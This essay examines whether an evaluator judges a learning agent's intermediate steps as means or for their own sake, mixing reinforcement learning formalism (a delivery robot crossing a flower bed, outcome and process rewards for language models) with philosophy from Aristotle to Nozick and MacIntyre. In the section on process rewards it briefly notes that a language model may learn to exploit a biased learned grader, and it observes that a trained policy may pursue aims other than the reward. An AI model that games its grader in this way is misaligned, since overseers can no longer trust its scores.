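# Judging the Intermediate Behaviour of Learning Agents: As a Means to a Goal or for Its Own Sake

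## What is the difference between judging a step by its result and judging it on its own terms?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the agent so that it more often does what tended to bring high rewards. Researchers have used this method to build programs that play Go, play video games and control robots, and companies now routinely use it to train language models, the systems behind chat assistants.

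Almost all of these agents take many steps to reach their goal. This intermediate behaviour includes the moves before checkmate, the route a robot drives, and the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. An evaluator can judge each step solely by what it contributes to the result, so that a detour is bad because it is slow and a sacrificed bishop is good because it wins the game. But an evaluator can also hold that some steps are good or bad whatever their result, so that a robot that tramples a flower bed has done something wrong even if the parcel arrives sooner. In philosophy, a thing has instrumental value because of what it leads to and terminal value for its own sake. Which of the two a designer has in mind affects which behaviour to reward, which milestones make sense, and what to test in the finished agent.

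### Reward and value

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. The environment then returns a new state s′ and a reward r with probability p(s′, r | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects them. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions. The policy may be random, so π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in s.

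Agents in this model aim at the return, the sum of rewards over time, and usually count later rewards for less. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, write it as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away counts for γ^(k−1) of its face value. With γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 the distant future weighs almost as much as the present.

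Three further quantities predict the return. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the company's Spinning Up course, defines them as follows:

- V^π(s), the value of a state: the expected return for an agent that starts in s and follows π.
- Q^π(s, a), the value of an action: the expected return for an agent that starts in s, takes a (whether or not π would have chosen it), and follows π from then on.
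- A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), the advantage: how much better or worse a is than what the policy usually does in s.

V* and Q* denote the value functions of an agent that acts as well as possible. All these value functions satisfy the Bellman equation, under which the value of a state equals the expected reward on the next step plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Rewards are therefore the only source of value in the model, and the value function passes that value back from the states where the environment gives reward to the states that lead there.

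The difference between reward and value is the technical version of the difference between ends and means. A designer uses the reward to define what counts as good. The reward, the environment's dynamics and the policy then determine the value function. In chess, the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, including every position before the end. A position with an extra queen has a reward of 0 but a high value, because it usually leads to a win. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding the extra queen directly, since an agent might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. They write that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Reward and value are easy to confuse, and Bista (2026) lists this confusion first among the practical pitfalls in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

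Rewards can also be appropriate before the finish. In the same chapter, Sutton and Barto suggest a small penalty at every step for jerky motion in a robot arm, and negative rewards for a can-collecting robot when it bumps into things. The mathematics allows a designer to reward or penalize any step, but it doesn't supply the reason for doing so.

### A parcel and a flower bed

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. It can cut across a flower bed, which takes two steps, or follow the path around it, which takes four. All other rewards are zero. Crossing the bed gives a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and taking the path gives 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so an evaluator who judges by result alone has to prefer crossing the bed.

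| State | Reward on entering it | V* from there |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 9 |
| In the flower bed | 0 | 10 |
| Path, first stretch | 0 | 8.1 |
| Path, second stretch | 0 | 9 |
| Path, third stretch | 0 | 10 |
| Parcel delivered | 10 | 0 |

Standing among the flowers earns nothing and is nevertheless as good a position as any on the board, because delivery is one step away. Measured against the best policy, choosing the path at the start has an advantage of 7.29 − 9 = −1.71. (Advantage is always relative to a policy. For a robot that tosses a coin at the start, V is 8.145, and the path's advantage is only −0.855.)

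If the crossing is also bad in itself, we can represent this with a penalty c on the first step, when the robot enters the bed. The return of that route falls to 9 − c, and the path becomes the better route once c exceeds 1.71. With c = 2, for instance, the bed route returns 7, so the robot should go round. The value of already being in the bed is still 10, because the penalty applies only on entry. The model can therefore represent the crossing, without contradiction, as both an excellent means and bad in itself.

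The figure of 1.71 measures how much the shortcut saves, not how much the flowers matter. For this pair of routes the break-even penalty is 10γ(1 − γ²), which drops to about 0.20 at a discount of 0.99 and to zero at γ = 1, where both routes return the full 10 and any penalty tips the choice. If the parcel were worth 100, the threshold at γ = 0.9 would be 17.1, and a robot penalised 2 for going through the flowers would still do so. When γ is below 1, a large enough reward for delivery will always outweigh a fixed penalty of this kind. Someone who thinks that no parcel justifies the damage needs a constraint instead of a penalty.

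### Telling means from ends

The philosophical distinction also has a simple mathematical form. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of deciding whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. The utility is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies, and her probability of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. Treating her therefore has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for not treating her, so treatment is the right choice even though the utility function does not include penicillin. Yudkowsky compares confusing the utility of an outcome with the expected utility of an action to a type error in a programming language, even though both are numbers.

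One way to test whether something is valued as a means or for its own sake is to change a person's beliefs while keeping their preferences fixed. If someone giving their sister penicillin to save her life learned that it causes pneumonia, they would stop valuing the penicillin but would value her life as much as before. Yudkowsky describes instrumental value as a planning shortcut, because aiming at a condition that reliably leads to what one wants saves effort. The shortcut can fail. A person who needs to get into a car does not tear off the door with a steam shovel, even though that would also get them in.

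Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, connect this vocabulary to reinforcement learning. They use a reward function to express a person's terminal goals and a value function to express how well a state serves those goals. In their opening example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream in front of an AI assistant. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to stay healthy. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second, but it observes the same choice in both.

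The flower bed has the same ambiguity. Suppose nobody minds about the flowers themselves, but crossing them brings a one-in-ten chance of a complaint one step later, with a reward of −19. The expected discounted loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 19 = 1.71, the same as the break-even cost from before. If the complaint were slightly worse, the robot should take the path, just as it should for an owner who cares about the flowers themselves. The two cases differ only when the consequences change. At night, for example, when nobody is about to complain, the robot has a reason to avoid the flowers only if the owner cares about them for their own sake.

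In reinforcement learning, a "terminal state" is the state in which an episode ends, and its value is always zero because no reward can follow it. The delivered parcel in the bottom row of the table is an example. "Terminal value" in the philosophical sense does not depend on timing. The damage to the flowers is a terminal evil even though it happens on the first step, while the delivery on the last step may be only a means, if the parcel holds medicine. Marklund and colleagues label one state in their model the "terminal goal" although the agent passes through it and continues. It is safest to use "terminal" only for worth and to call the end of an episode the last step or the final state.

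### What people value, what training pays for, what the agent pursues

The evaluator's judgment and the reward can differ, although the parcel example has so far assumed that they always agree. Any step therefore raises three separate questions: whether the evaluator values it for its own sake, whether the training signal rewards it directly, and whether the trained agent pursues or avoids it for its own sake. Answering one does not answer the other two.

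Suppose the owner loves the flowers but the robot has no sensor that can detect them. The owner regards the crossing as bad in itself, but the reward depends only on delivery, so training treats the crossing purely as a means. Now suppose a courier company has no interest in gardens but has noticed that muddy wheels lead to damaged parcels, so it adds a penalty of 2 for entering the bed. The company intends the penalty as a rule of thumb for protecting parcels, but in training it has exactly the same effect as a penalty for something bad in itself, even after someone fits better wheels.

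The reward used in training normally differs from what people value, particularly when that reward is learned from data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a setting in which the true reward function is unknown and the system has to learn it from human feedback. Marklund and colleagues write r for the reward that expresses what the human wants and r̂ for the proxy used in training. They argue that the common ways of learning r̂ tend to give high reward to states that a person values only because they expect good things to follow.

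What training rewards can also differ from what the agent ends up pursuing. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Training leaves the agent with a policy. Suppose a robot trained with c = 2 keeps to the path. It may have learned to avoid flowers in general, to follow grey paving wherever it finds any, or to repeat one sequence of turns that works in one garden. All three policies collect the same return during training. They would behave differently in a garden where the paving runs through the tulips, and only a test of that sort gives much evidence about which one the robot has. A high score in training therefore does not show that the policy has the reward, or anything else in particular, as its aim. The textbook statement that the agent learns to maximise its reward is a fair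 description of what the algorithm is for.

### Why look at a step at all?

An evaluator can inspect intermediate behaviour without thinking it has any worth of its own. Evaluators have at least four reasons to inspect it, and people discussing AI training often don't distinguish between them.

One reason to judge a step on its own terms is that the step matters in itself. Crushing the flowers is a loss whether or not the parcel arrives, because they are living things or belong to someone.

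A step can also be evidence of how reliable the method is. A robot that reaches the right door by driving at random has delivered its parcel, but it will probably fail next time. Ordinary outcome-based training ignores this evidence. *PentestJudge* (2025), a paper on evaluating agents that carry out security tests, notes that training on checkable results generally does not examine how the model reached its solution.

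Judging steps also helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a long episode were responsible for its result. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that writes five steps of reasoning and makes a logical error in the third. Training on the outcome alone may penalise the whole sequence, including the two sound steps before the error, whereas feedback on each step can penalise the error itself. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise recommends step-level feedback when the outcome reveals little about where the reasoning failed. Designers of robots and game-playing programs have long added intermediate rewards for the same purpose. This is called reward shaping, and under a known condition it leaves the best policy unchanged.

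Finally, it may be impossible to check the result. The customer might be away for a month, or the agent might have produced strategic advice whose quality nobody can establish in time. Only the steps are then left to grade. That is a good reason to grade them, but doing so may not help. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) includes models that grade reasoning steps among the techniques that do well in mathematics and coding, where outcomes are verifiable, but struggle to extend to complex, open-ended domains.

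The crossing has terminal value (here, negative) only because of the worth of the flowers themselves. The evaluator's other reasons for examining it can disappear. If the owner has a record of ten thousand deliveries under realistic conditions, the log of any single trip adds little evidence about reliability. Once training ends, there is no more credit to assign. With a camera at the customer's door, the owner can check the result. A crossing would still harm the flowers in all three cases. The distinction also affects how a designer should maintain the cost c. If c stands for harm to the flowers, better knowledge of delivery routes gives no reason to change it. If c is there because crossings used to predict damaged parcels, the designer should revise it whenever the prediction changes, and drop it when the prediction fails.

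### Outcome and process rewards in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert and colleagues, 2023) fits this into the formal model by treating the text so far as what the agent observes and the next token as its action. The policy is the model's rule for assigning probabilities to possible next tokens. The reward arrives once, after the last token, and the discount is 1, so discounting does not shrink the reward for a longer answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, uses a coarser description in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. Under that description a response has no intermediate behaviour to judge, because the reasoning, the false starts and the answer are all part of the same action.

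The name in both titles refers to a training method that became standard with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three stages. Developers first train a language model on examples of questions with good answers. They then collect people's preferences between pieces of text and train a second model, the reward model, to score text according to those preferences. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Since late 2024, much of the innovation has moved to what Lambert and his co-workers named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on a piece of code. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails.

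An outcome reward is one number for the complete response, while a process reward is a number for an individual step, given the prompt and the steps before it. *VeriGate* (2026) gives both definitions and describes outcome rewards as reliable when the checker is trustworthy, but sparse and with no direct information about which steps were useful. Process rewards are denser, but they usually come from a learned model that can be biased and that the language model may learn to exploit. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the step grades needed to train such models come from human annotators who check each line, from automated procedures, or from a mixture of the two.

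A process reward can judge a step on its own terms or by the result it is likely to lead to. According to *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers have trained process reward models either to verify reasoning steps or to predict the final return. A predictive grade is an estimate of the value function, given before the final outcome. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) discusses several methods that work this way, scoring progress by the probability of eventual success from a given point. Reasoning such as "puzzles of this type usually come out at 12" may well raise the chance of a correct answer, so a predictive grader would reward it, while a grader that checks validity would reject it.

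Even the designers of the validity grader may want sound steps only because they tend to produce right answers, rather than for their own sake. This has been the main motive in the research literature. *PentestJudge* reports that researchers have studied process evaluation as a way to improve final outcomes in training.

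## Can a means also be valuable for its own sake?

A step can be both a good means and good in itself, just as crossing the flower bed was a good means but bad in itself. Philosophers disagree about two harder questions. The first is whether a thing's usefulness can be part of what makes it valuable for its own sake. The second is whether people who come to value a means for its own sake have found something valuable or made a mistake.

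### Making and acting

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that some ends are activities and others are products that outlast the activity, such as a ship. He thinks a product is better than the activity that made it. Crafts can be ranked in the same way. Bridle-making serves riding, and riding serves military strategy, so victory ranks above the bridle. He argues that the series has to stop at something people want for its own sake, because otherwise "our desire would be empty and vain".

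This makes most intermediate behaviour look like bridle-making. But in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* Aristotle separates making, which has an end outside itself, from acting, which is its own end when done well. By action he means conduct that expresses a person's character and judgment about how to live, such as keeping faith or standing one's ground. He also says that a deliberate mistake is worse than an involuntary one in matters of virtue and practical wisdom, but better in a craft, since a potter who spoils a pot on purpose still knows how to make one.

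A great deal of conduct is both a means to a goal and valuable for its own sake. In *Aristotle on Action* (1978), J. L. Ackrill imagines a just man who pays off a debt by mending his neighbour's fence. The man does only one thing, although mending a fence is making and paying a debt is acting. The natural answer is that what he does has two descriptions, each with its own standard. We judge the mending by the resulting fence, and the repayment by whether he owed the debt and mended the fence for that reason.

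Korsgaard (1986), in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, develops this answer with Aristotle's distinction between a process and an activity. Walking to the bank is a process because it has a purpose outside itself, is complete only on arrival, and can be done quickly or slowly. Taking a walk is an activity, complete at every moment, although the legs may move in the same way. Some people also turn a process into an activity. An architect who loves her work starts another house as soon as she finishes one, so she isn't building only for the sake of the house. Korsgaard calls her building a conditional end, because she pursues it for its own sake but its value depends on somebody wanting the houses.

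Because of this dependence, someone with a conditional end may look for occasions to pursue it but should not create them. Aristotle remarks that a man would seem murderous if he turned his friends into enemies to have a battle, however fine courage is. Similarly, a doctor who lives for healing has no reason to spread disease.

Aristotle thinks that a means can also be valuable for its own sake. People would choose honour, pleasure and virtue even if nothing came of them, he says, but they also choose them for the sake of happiness. In notes to his translation, Reeve gives the example of practical wisdom, which is worth exercising both for its own sake and for the sake of theoretical wisdom. These things would be valuable even if they weren't useful. Korsgaard finds a closer connection between usefulness and value for its own sake in Aristotle's remarks on amusement. People need relaxation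 because they cannot work continuously, and this need gives detective stories their place in a life. But people read them because they enjoy them, not just for the benefit, as they would visit the dentist.

Aristotle also denies that a right result shows good deliberation. A person who reaches the right action through a false premise has not deliberated well. The same is true of the solver who writes 12 because puzzles of this type usually come out at 12, even when 12 is correct. A scoundrel who efficiently works out how to do great evil hasn't deliberated well either, so Aristotle's standard covers both the end and the reasoning that leads to it.

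### Where value comes from and how people value things

Philosophers commonly treat "intrinsic" and "instrumental" as opposites. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness* (first published in 1983), argues that this conflates two distinctions. Intrinsic and extrinsic goodness differ in their source. An intrinsically good thing has its goodness in itself, while an extrinsically good thing gets its goodness from something else. Final and instrumental goods differ in whether people value them for their own sake or as means to something else. Terminal value corresponds to Korsgaard's "final" goodness and implies nothing about the source of the value.

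If we keep the contrasts separate, something can be good as an end even though its goodness comes from outside it. Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one will not swap it for a plastic parka, even a warmer one, and they may list the coat with travel and peace of mind among the things they have always wanted. Yet without cold weather, nobody would have cared about coats. Eric Brown, commenting on the blog post *Distinguished Distinctions* (2007), finds the same combination in Stoic ethics, where health is valuable as an end but only conditionally.

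Korsgaard thinks that merging the contrasts distorts ethics in one of two ways. If having intrinsic value just means that somebody values the thing as an end, then whatever anyone pursues as an end becomes intrinsically good. If instead, as the philosopher G. E. Moore held, ends must be intrinsically good, then their value doesn't depend on anyone's interest in them, which she finds mysterious. Kant's view of happiness fits neither account, because everyone wants happiness as an end, but Kant thinks it is good only in a person who has a good will.

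This is a problem for the test from Yudkowsky's penicillin example, in which we change someone's beliefs about what a thing leads to and see whether they still want it. The coat fails that test because its owner would stop wanting it if there were no cold. Another test is to offer a substitute that does the same job. Together, the two tests distinguish three cases.

| | Still wanted when no longer useful? | Still preferred to an equally useful substitute? |
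|---|---|---|
| Penicillin for a sister | No | No |
| The mink coat | No | Yes |
| The sister's life | Yes | Yes |

The substitute has to match every effect that matters to the person. If the owner would happily accept a parka that impressed the neighbours just as much, the coat was a means. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, similarly warns that a means that reliably accompanies something of terminal value is easy to mistake for a terminal value. He suggests thought experiments that separate the two, such as asking whether biodiversity still matters in the case of a rare rodent whose existence affects nothing else.

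Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the need for two distinctions but thinks Korsgaard drew them badly. In her example, Rudolph values his wedding ring because of his marriage. He values it neither for itself nor for anything it does for him, so his attitude fits neither of Korsgaard's categories, ends and means. Penicillin was also useful for thousands of years before anybody knew it, so "instrumental" must also describe a way of having value that doesn't depend on people's attitudes. Langton therefore makes instrumental value a subspecies of extrinsic value and applies the scheme both to the value things have and to the way people value them. This matters for judging conduct because it lets us say that money has only instrumental value and that the miser, who values it for its own sake, is mistaken. Korsgaard's coat shows how someone can coherently treat a useful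 thing as an end, but it takes a further argument to show that the owner is right to do so.

### Lincoln's pen

Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, offers a candidate for that argument. He uses "intrinsic value" for what Korsgaard calls final value, and holds that it can sometimes depend partly on instrumental value. His example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen is otherwise ordinary, but it helped to bring a great deal of good into the world, though it stopped serving that purpose long ago. Kagan suggests that because of this history the world is richer for the pen's continued existence, and that we could reasonably value it for its own sake.

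Whether a means can also be valuable for its own sake depends on what such value requires. Thomas Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) distinguishes a strict view, which asks whether a universe containing only the thing being valued would be good, from a looser one, which asks how much of the world's overall goodness is located in that thing. The pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation fails the strict test, because a universe containing only the pen would have no Lincoln and no Proclamation, but it could still pass the looser one. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen agree with Kagan in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), and their much-discussed example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana.

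Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that none of these things has final value on any account of final value that Kagan's side has offered. On one account, final value is value that does not derive from the value of something else. But the pen is supposed to have final value because it was useful, and it was useful because freeing the slaves was good. "Because" is transitive, so the pen's value derives from the value of something else. The same argument applies to the coat. Tucker argues that it also applies to Diana's dress, even though the dress's admirers appeal only to her having owned it, because the dress would lose its value if she had been a villain. He repeats the argument for accounts based on what it is fitting to care about, and for accounts based on direct contribution to the value of the world.

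He thinks the pen and the dress have sentimental value instead. They stir people's feelings and matter to those people, which is different from being good impartially. He also objects to inferring that something is valuable because people value it. Some people love what others hate, so if valuing something were enough to make it finally good, and hating it enough to make it finally bad, the same object could be both.

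This last objection seems right, but the argument from transitivity is less secure. Tucker takes caring about a thing "for its own sake" to exclude cases where caring about it is fitting because caring about something else is fitting, and Kagan disputes that exclusion. We admire a rescue at sea because lives matter, and risking drowning for a hat would not be admirable, but it doesn't follow that we admire the survivors and not the rescue. Kagan's side still needs an account of final value that allows for this. Until someone provides one, the pen is good evidence of how people treat useful things but weak evidence of what those things are worth.

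### Money and virtue

John Stuart Mill faced a similar question because he held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. In *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argues that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it. But some people also desire virtue for its own sake, and misers desire money for its own sake, although money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles.

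Mill explains this by association. People first want money as a means to other pleasures, but after long associating it with those pleasures, they come to want it for its own sake, often more than anything it could buy. He says that having money has then become part of their happiness. He treats virtue the same way. He sees happiness as a whole made up of parts, and something that began as a means to it can become one of them.

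Moore replied in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that these admissions contradict Mill's position. If pleasure is the only thing people desire for itself, they cannot also desire money for itself, and calling coins part of happiness doesn't make them a pleasure. If Mill meant that the thought of owning coins is pleasant, the coins are still only a means to that thought. Moore attributed the contradiction to the word "end", which can mean what people desire or what is worth desiring.

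Mill's account is plausible as psychology, and psychologists have since studied how means turn into ends. As an argument about worth, it depends entirely on his premise that desire is the evidence for desirability, and the miser is a reason to doubt that premise. Mill is more careful later in the chapter, where he says that the product of habit carries no presumption of being intrinsically good. He would also tolerate the love of money or power only within limits, because it often makes a person harmful to others, but would cultivate the love of virtue as strongly as possible, because it makes a person a blessing to them.

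He bases that preference on consequences. Temptation comes irregularly, and a person who keeps promises only when doing so seems useful will break some that he should have kept. So an evaluator who cares only about results can have good reason to want people not to judge their own steps by results alone. Such an evaluator values honesty as a means but wants honest people to keep valuing it for its own sake.

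### Ends that depend on their price

John Dewey argued against fixing ends before considering means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he retells Charles Lamb's comic story about the origin of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and people touch the carcasses and lick their fingers. From then on, whenever they want pork, they build a house, shut pigs in it and burn it down. Dewey says this would be sensible if the value of the pork were independent of what it took to get it. It is ridiculous because the end the villagers bring about includes the burned house as well as the pork.

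Dewey treats an end as a plan for dealing with some present difficulty. He calls this plan an end-in-view, and we learn whether it is any good by working out the means. A person who discovers that pursuing a goal would ruin his health has learned something about the goal. If he does reach it, the result becomes a condition of whatever he does next, so no end is purely final. Dewey thought that people who say "the end justifies the means" make the villagers' mistake of picking out one consequence as the end and ignoring the others that the same means will produce.

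This advice about deliberation is hard to fault, but it doesn't show that means have terminal value. The villagers could reject house-burning on purely instrumental grounds, because they need houses to sleep in. The story shows that an evaluator has to count everything a course of action brings about, including what it uses up. Someone who judges only by results can accept that by adding to the list of results. Revising a plan when its drawbacks emerge is also different from revising its goal. Someone who gives up a punishing diet may still have the goal they started with, which was to be healthy.

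Frankfurt (2009), in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, argues that final ends, the things people care about for their own sake, are also useful. Without them, he says, no activity would have a point, and the resulting boredom would wear away a person's attention and sense of being alive. He also concludes that the work of pursuing a goal can have terminal value because it is useful, since people need useful work for its own sake.

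The claim about final ends concerns the value of having them, which is separate from the value of their objects. If collecting stamps rescues a widower from despair, he has an excellent reason to become a collector, but the stamps are worth no more than before. He also benefits only if he comes to care about stamps. Frankfurt's claim about useful work goes further, and it is the most convincing of the arguments considered so far that means can have terminal value. A life spent working towards something worthwhile does seem better because of the work as well as the product. But the value lies in the worker's life. If a machine could deliver the same product and the work enriched no one's life, the argument would give no reason to prefer the longer route.

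### Limits on what anyone may do

All these positions concern how much good there is in a step. Kant's ethics also contains a different kind of principle. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he tells us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" is important because everyone who buys bread uses a baker as a means. Kant's example of a violation is a borrower who promises to repay a loan, knowing he never will. The lender cannot agree to this, because the scheme works only if he doesn't know about it.

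In her 1986 paper, Korsgaard reconstructs the argument behind Kant's formula of humanity. People regard the ends they choose as good, although these ends are good only conditionally. The source of that goodness cannot be desire, because desires can themselves be bad, so it must be rational choice. Anyone who claims this power to confer value for herself has to recognise it in everyone else, and so cannot override their choices without undermining her own.

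Langton rejects this account of human worth, on which people matter because they value things as ends. She discusses Maria von Herbert, a reader of Kant's who wrote to him in 1791 after a love affair collapsed and later told him that nothing attracted her any more. On this account, it is hard to say why someone in her state matters. Theunissen (2023), in *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, keeps the Kantian thought that people have a value which limits how we may act towards them, but denies that this value is absolute. One can therefore accept Kant's formula without accepting his defence of it.

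An "end" in Kant's formula is also something to respect, not a goal to bring about, as producing more lenders would be. Treating a lender as an end means respecting his worth, which restricts the means that others may use. Robert Nozick named such restrictions "side constraints" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He contrasts them with a "utilitarianism of rights", under which people should minimise violations of rights.

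Suppose that five people will each be murdered unless Anna murders one other person. If her goal is to minimise murders, she compares one with five and kills. A side constraint removes the murder from her options before she compares anything, so she refuses, and the five die. Nozick himself asked whether this is irrational, since if murder is so terrible, five are surely worse than one. Philosophers now call this the paradox of deontology. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Samuel Scheffler pressed the point at length in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Those who judge acts solely by results don't face this paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes a basic form of their view, on which an act is right or wrong only according to whether its consequences are intrinsically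 better than those of the alternatives.

Nozick replies that people are separate. We accept a painful visit to the dentist because the same person later benefits. When one person dies for five, the victim loses the only life he has and other people benefit, but no larger being gains. This explains why Anna cannot tell her victim that the deal is good overall, but not why she should give his complaint more weight than the identical complaints of the five, who are separate people too.

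Another reply is that a constraint gives each person her own task. Anna's is not to commit murder, and other people are responsible for the murders they commit. One can also write this as an outcome that refers to the agent. But critics can describe a case in which the same person would commit all the murders. Suppose Anna planted a bomb yesterday that will kill five people, and she can stop it today only by killing a bystander. Anna would be responsible for the deaths in either case, yet most people who accept the constraint still think she may not kill the bystander.

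In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel considers the act from the agent's point of view. He imagines a man who needs a car to get injured friends to hospital, and who could make its owner hand over the keys by twisting her grandchild's arm. If the man does this, he aims at the child's pain. He must twist harder if the first twist doesn't hurt enough, so evil guides what he does for as long as the plan lasts. This explains better than any head-count why it matters that a harm is a *means*, because an agent adjusts his conduct to bring about an intended means but not an unintended side effect. The explanation is less satisfying for the five, who may reasonably ask why what Anna aims at should outweigh their lives.

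Nagel and Frances Kamm later defended constraints by appealing to people's moral status. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five murders, then everyone, including the five, would be someone whom others may kill to save enough other people. If it is impermissible, everyone is inviolable, even those who are murdered. Critics answer that moral status can include more than inviolability. A morality that permitted the killing would make everyone more worth saving, and it isn't obvious which status is better to have.

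None of these replies will convince someone who assumes that the reason not to murder is that murders are bad events of which there should be fewer. But the charge of irrationality depends on that assumption. Anna never adopted the goal of minimising murders, so she isn't pursuing it incompetently. Her position is consistent, and the dispute is over whether it is justified. Many of its defenders waver when very many lives are at stake. Nozick declined to decide whether side constraints may be broken to prevent a moral catastrophe. If a constraint may be broken to prevent a million deaths, it can be outweighed, although not by any ordinary success.

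### Goods that only the practice contains

Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), describes a bright child with no interest in chess. An adult offers the child sweets for playing and more for winning, and sets the game at a level where the child can win with effort. While sweets are the child's only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if it can do so without being caught. The adult hopes that the child will eventually find reasons to play in the game itself, such as analytical skill and strategic imagination. A child who plays for those reasons would harm only itself by cheating.

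The sweets are external to chess, as are money and fame, because there is always some other way to get them. People can get internal goods only through chess or something very like it, and only those with experience of the practice can recognise them. MacIntyre defines a practice as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as chess or architecture, but not noughts and crosses or bricklaying.

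Internal goods differ from money in Mill's example, which people first wanted for what it could buy. The child learns to see something that was already there in chess, rather than transferring its love of sweets to the game. If MacIntyre is right, the sweets were a means of getting the child to value something that deserved it, and the change is a discovery rather than a confusion. His account is least convincing when a practice is worthless or cruel, since torturers can have exacting standards too. He concedes that some practices may be evil, so an evaluator needs other grounds for deciding which standards of excellence deserve respect.

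### Reading someone else's notebook

Suppose a laboratory assistant hands in a correct measurement and her supervisor reads her notebook to see how she got it. She guessed a calibration constant and happened to be right. She then spent two days on checks that found nothing. She also copied a colleague's private data without asking.

A supervisor who cares only about results will treat all of this as evidence about the next measurement. Aristotle would have him count the lucky guess as a failure already, because she reached the truth through something she had no reason to believe. On Korsgaard's account, he can value the checks for their own sake as long as checking is useful in the laboratory, but he has reason to worry if the assistant starts introducing errors to have something to find. Kagan would go further and let him credit the two days even though they achieved nothing this time, while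 Tucker would ask whether he is merely fond of careful people. If he follows Mill, he should encourage her to love accuracy beyond what any one measurement requires, because laboratories that employ such people make fewer mistakes. Dewey would also ask him whether either of them considered if the last decimal place was worth having once it was clear that it would take two days. Frankfurt's argument is relevant to whether she has work worth doing, but is little help in grading a particular page.

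A supervisor who accepts side constraints can judge the copying of the data without looking at the measurement, because he only has to decide whether she was entitled to copy it, not how bad the copying was compared with the benefit. To judge the checks as MacIntyre would, he needs enough laboratory experience to tell good checking from busywork, so an accountant who added up the hours would be the wrong judge.

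These demands also require different evidence. The notebook shows that she copied the data, and an expert can tell from it whether the checks were well designed, but not why she made them. Aristotle says in Book II that an act is done virtuously only if the person knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a settled character. Over years of working with her, the supervisor may learn whether she meets these conditions. Even if he had only the notebook, or if whoever kept it might have no motives at all, he could still apply the constraint and the standards of the craft.

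## Can a reward function express a judgement of conduct as well as of results?

The supervisor could condemn the copying of the data without looking at the measurement. A designer who wants a learning agent to respect such a verdict has to turn it into numbers for the agent to maximise. Whether this means going back to judging by results depends on what the designer is allowed to attach the numbers to.

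### Three places to attach reward

Suppose the delivery robot can reach a customer's door by a public path or across a neighbour's lawn. The routes are equally long, the robot delivers the parcel either way, and the ground is frozen, so crossing the lawn leaves no mark. The neighbour objects to trespassers but is happy for the robot to cross if it rings her bell and asks first.

A final-state reward depends only on how things stand at the end. A transition reward, also called a Markov reward, is the standard kind and depends on the state, the action and the next state in a single step. A history reward can depend on everything that happened along the way. The table shows the totals, ignoring discounting, when delivery is worth 10 and the penalty is 2.

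| What the robot does | Final-state reward | Transition reward | History reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the path | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Asks, then crosses the lawn | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Crosses without asking | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The final-state reward is the same for both routes because they lead to the same final state. The flower bed was an easier case because the flowers are still crushed when the parcel arrives. A trespass on frozen ground, or a glance at someone's private file, may leave nothing behind to penalise. The transition reward can penalise crossing the lawn without penalising the path, but a robot that asked permission gets the same penalty as one that didn't. The robot's state includes only its position, which is the same at the edge of the lawn whether or not it rang the bell.

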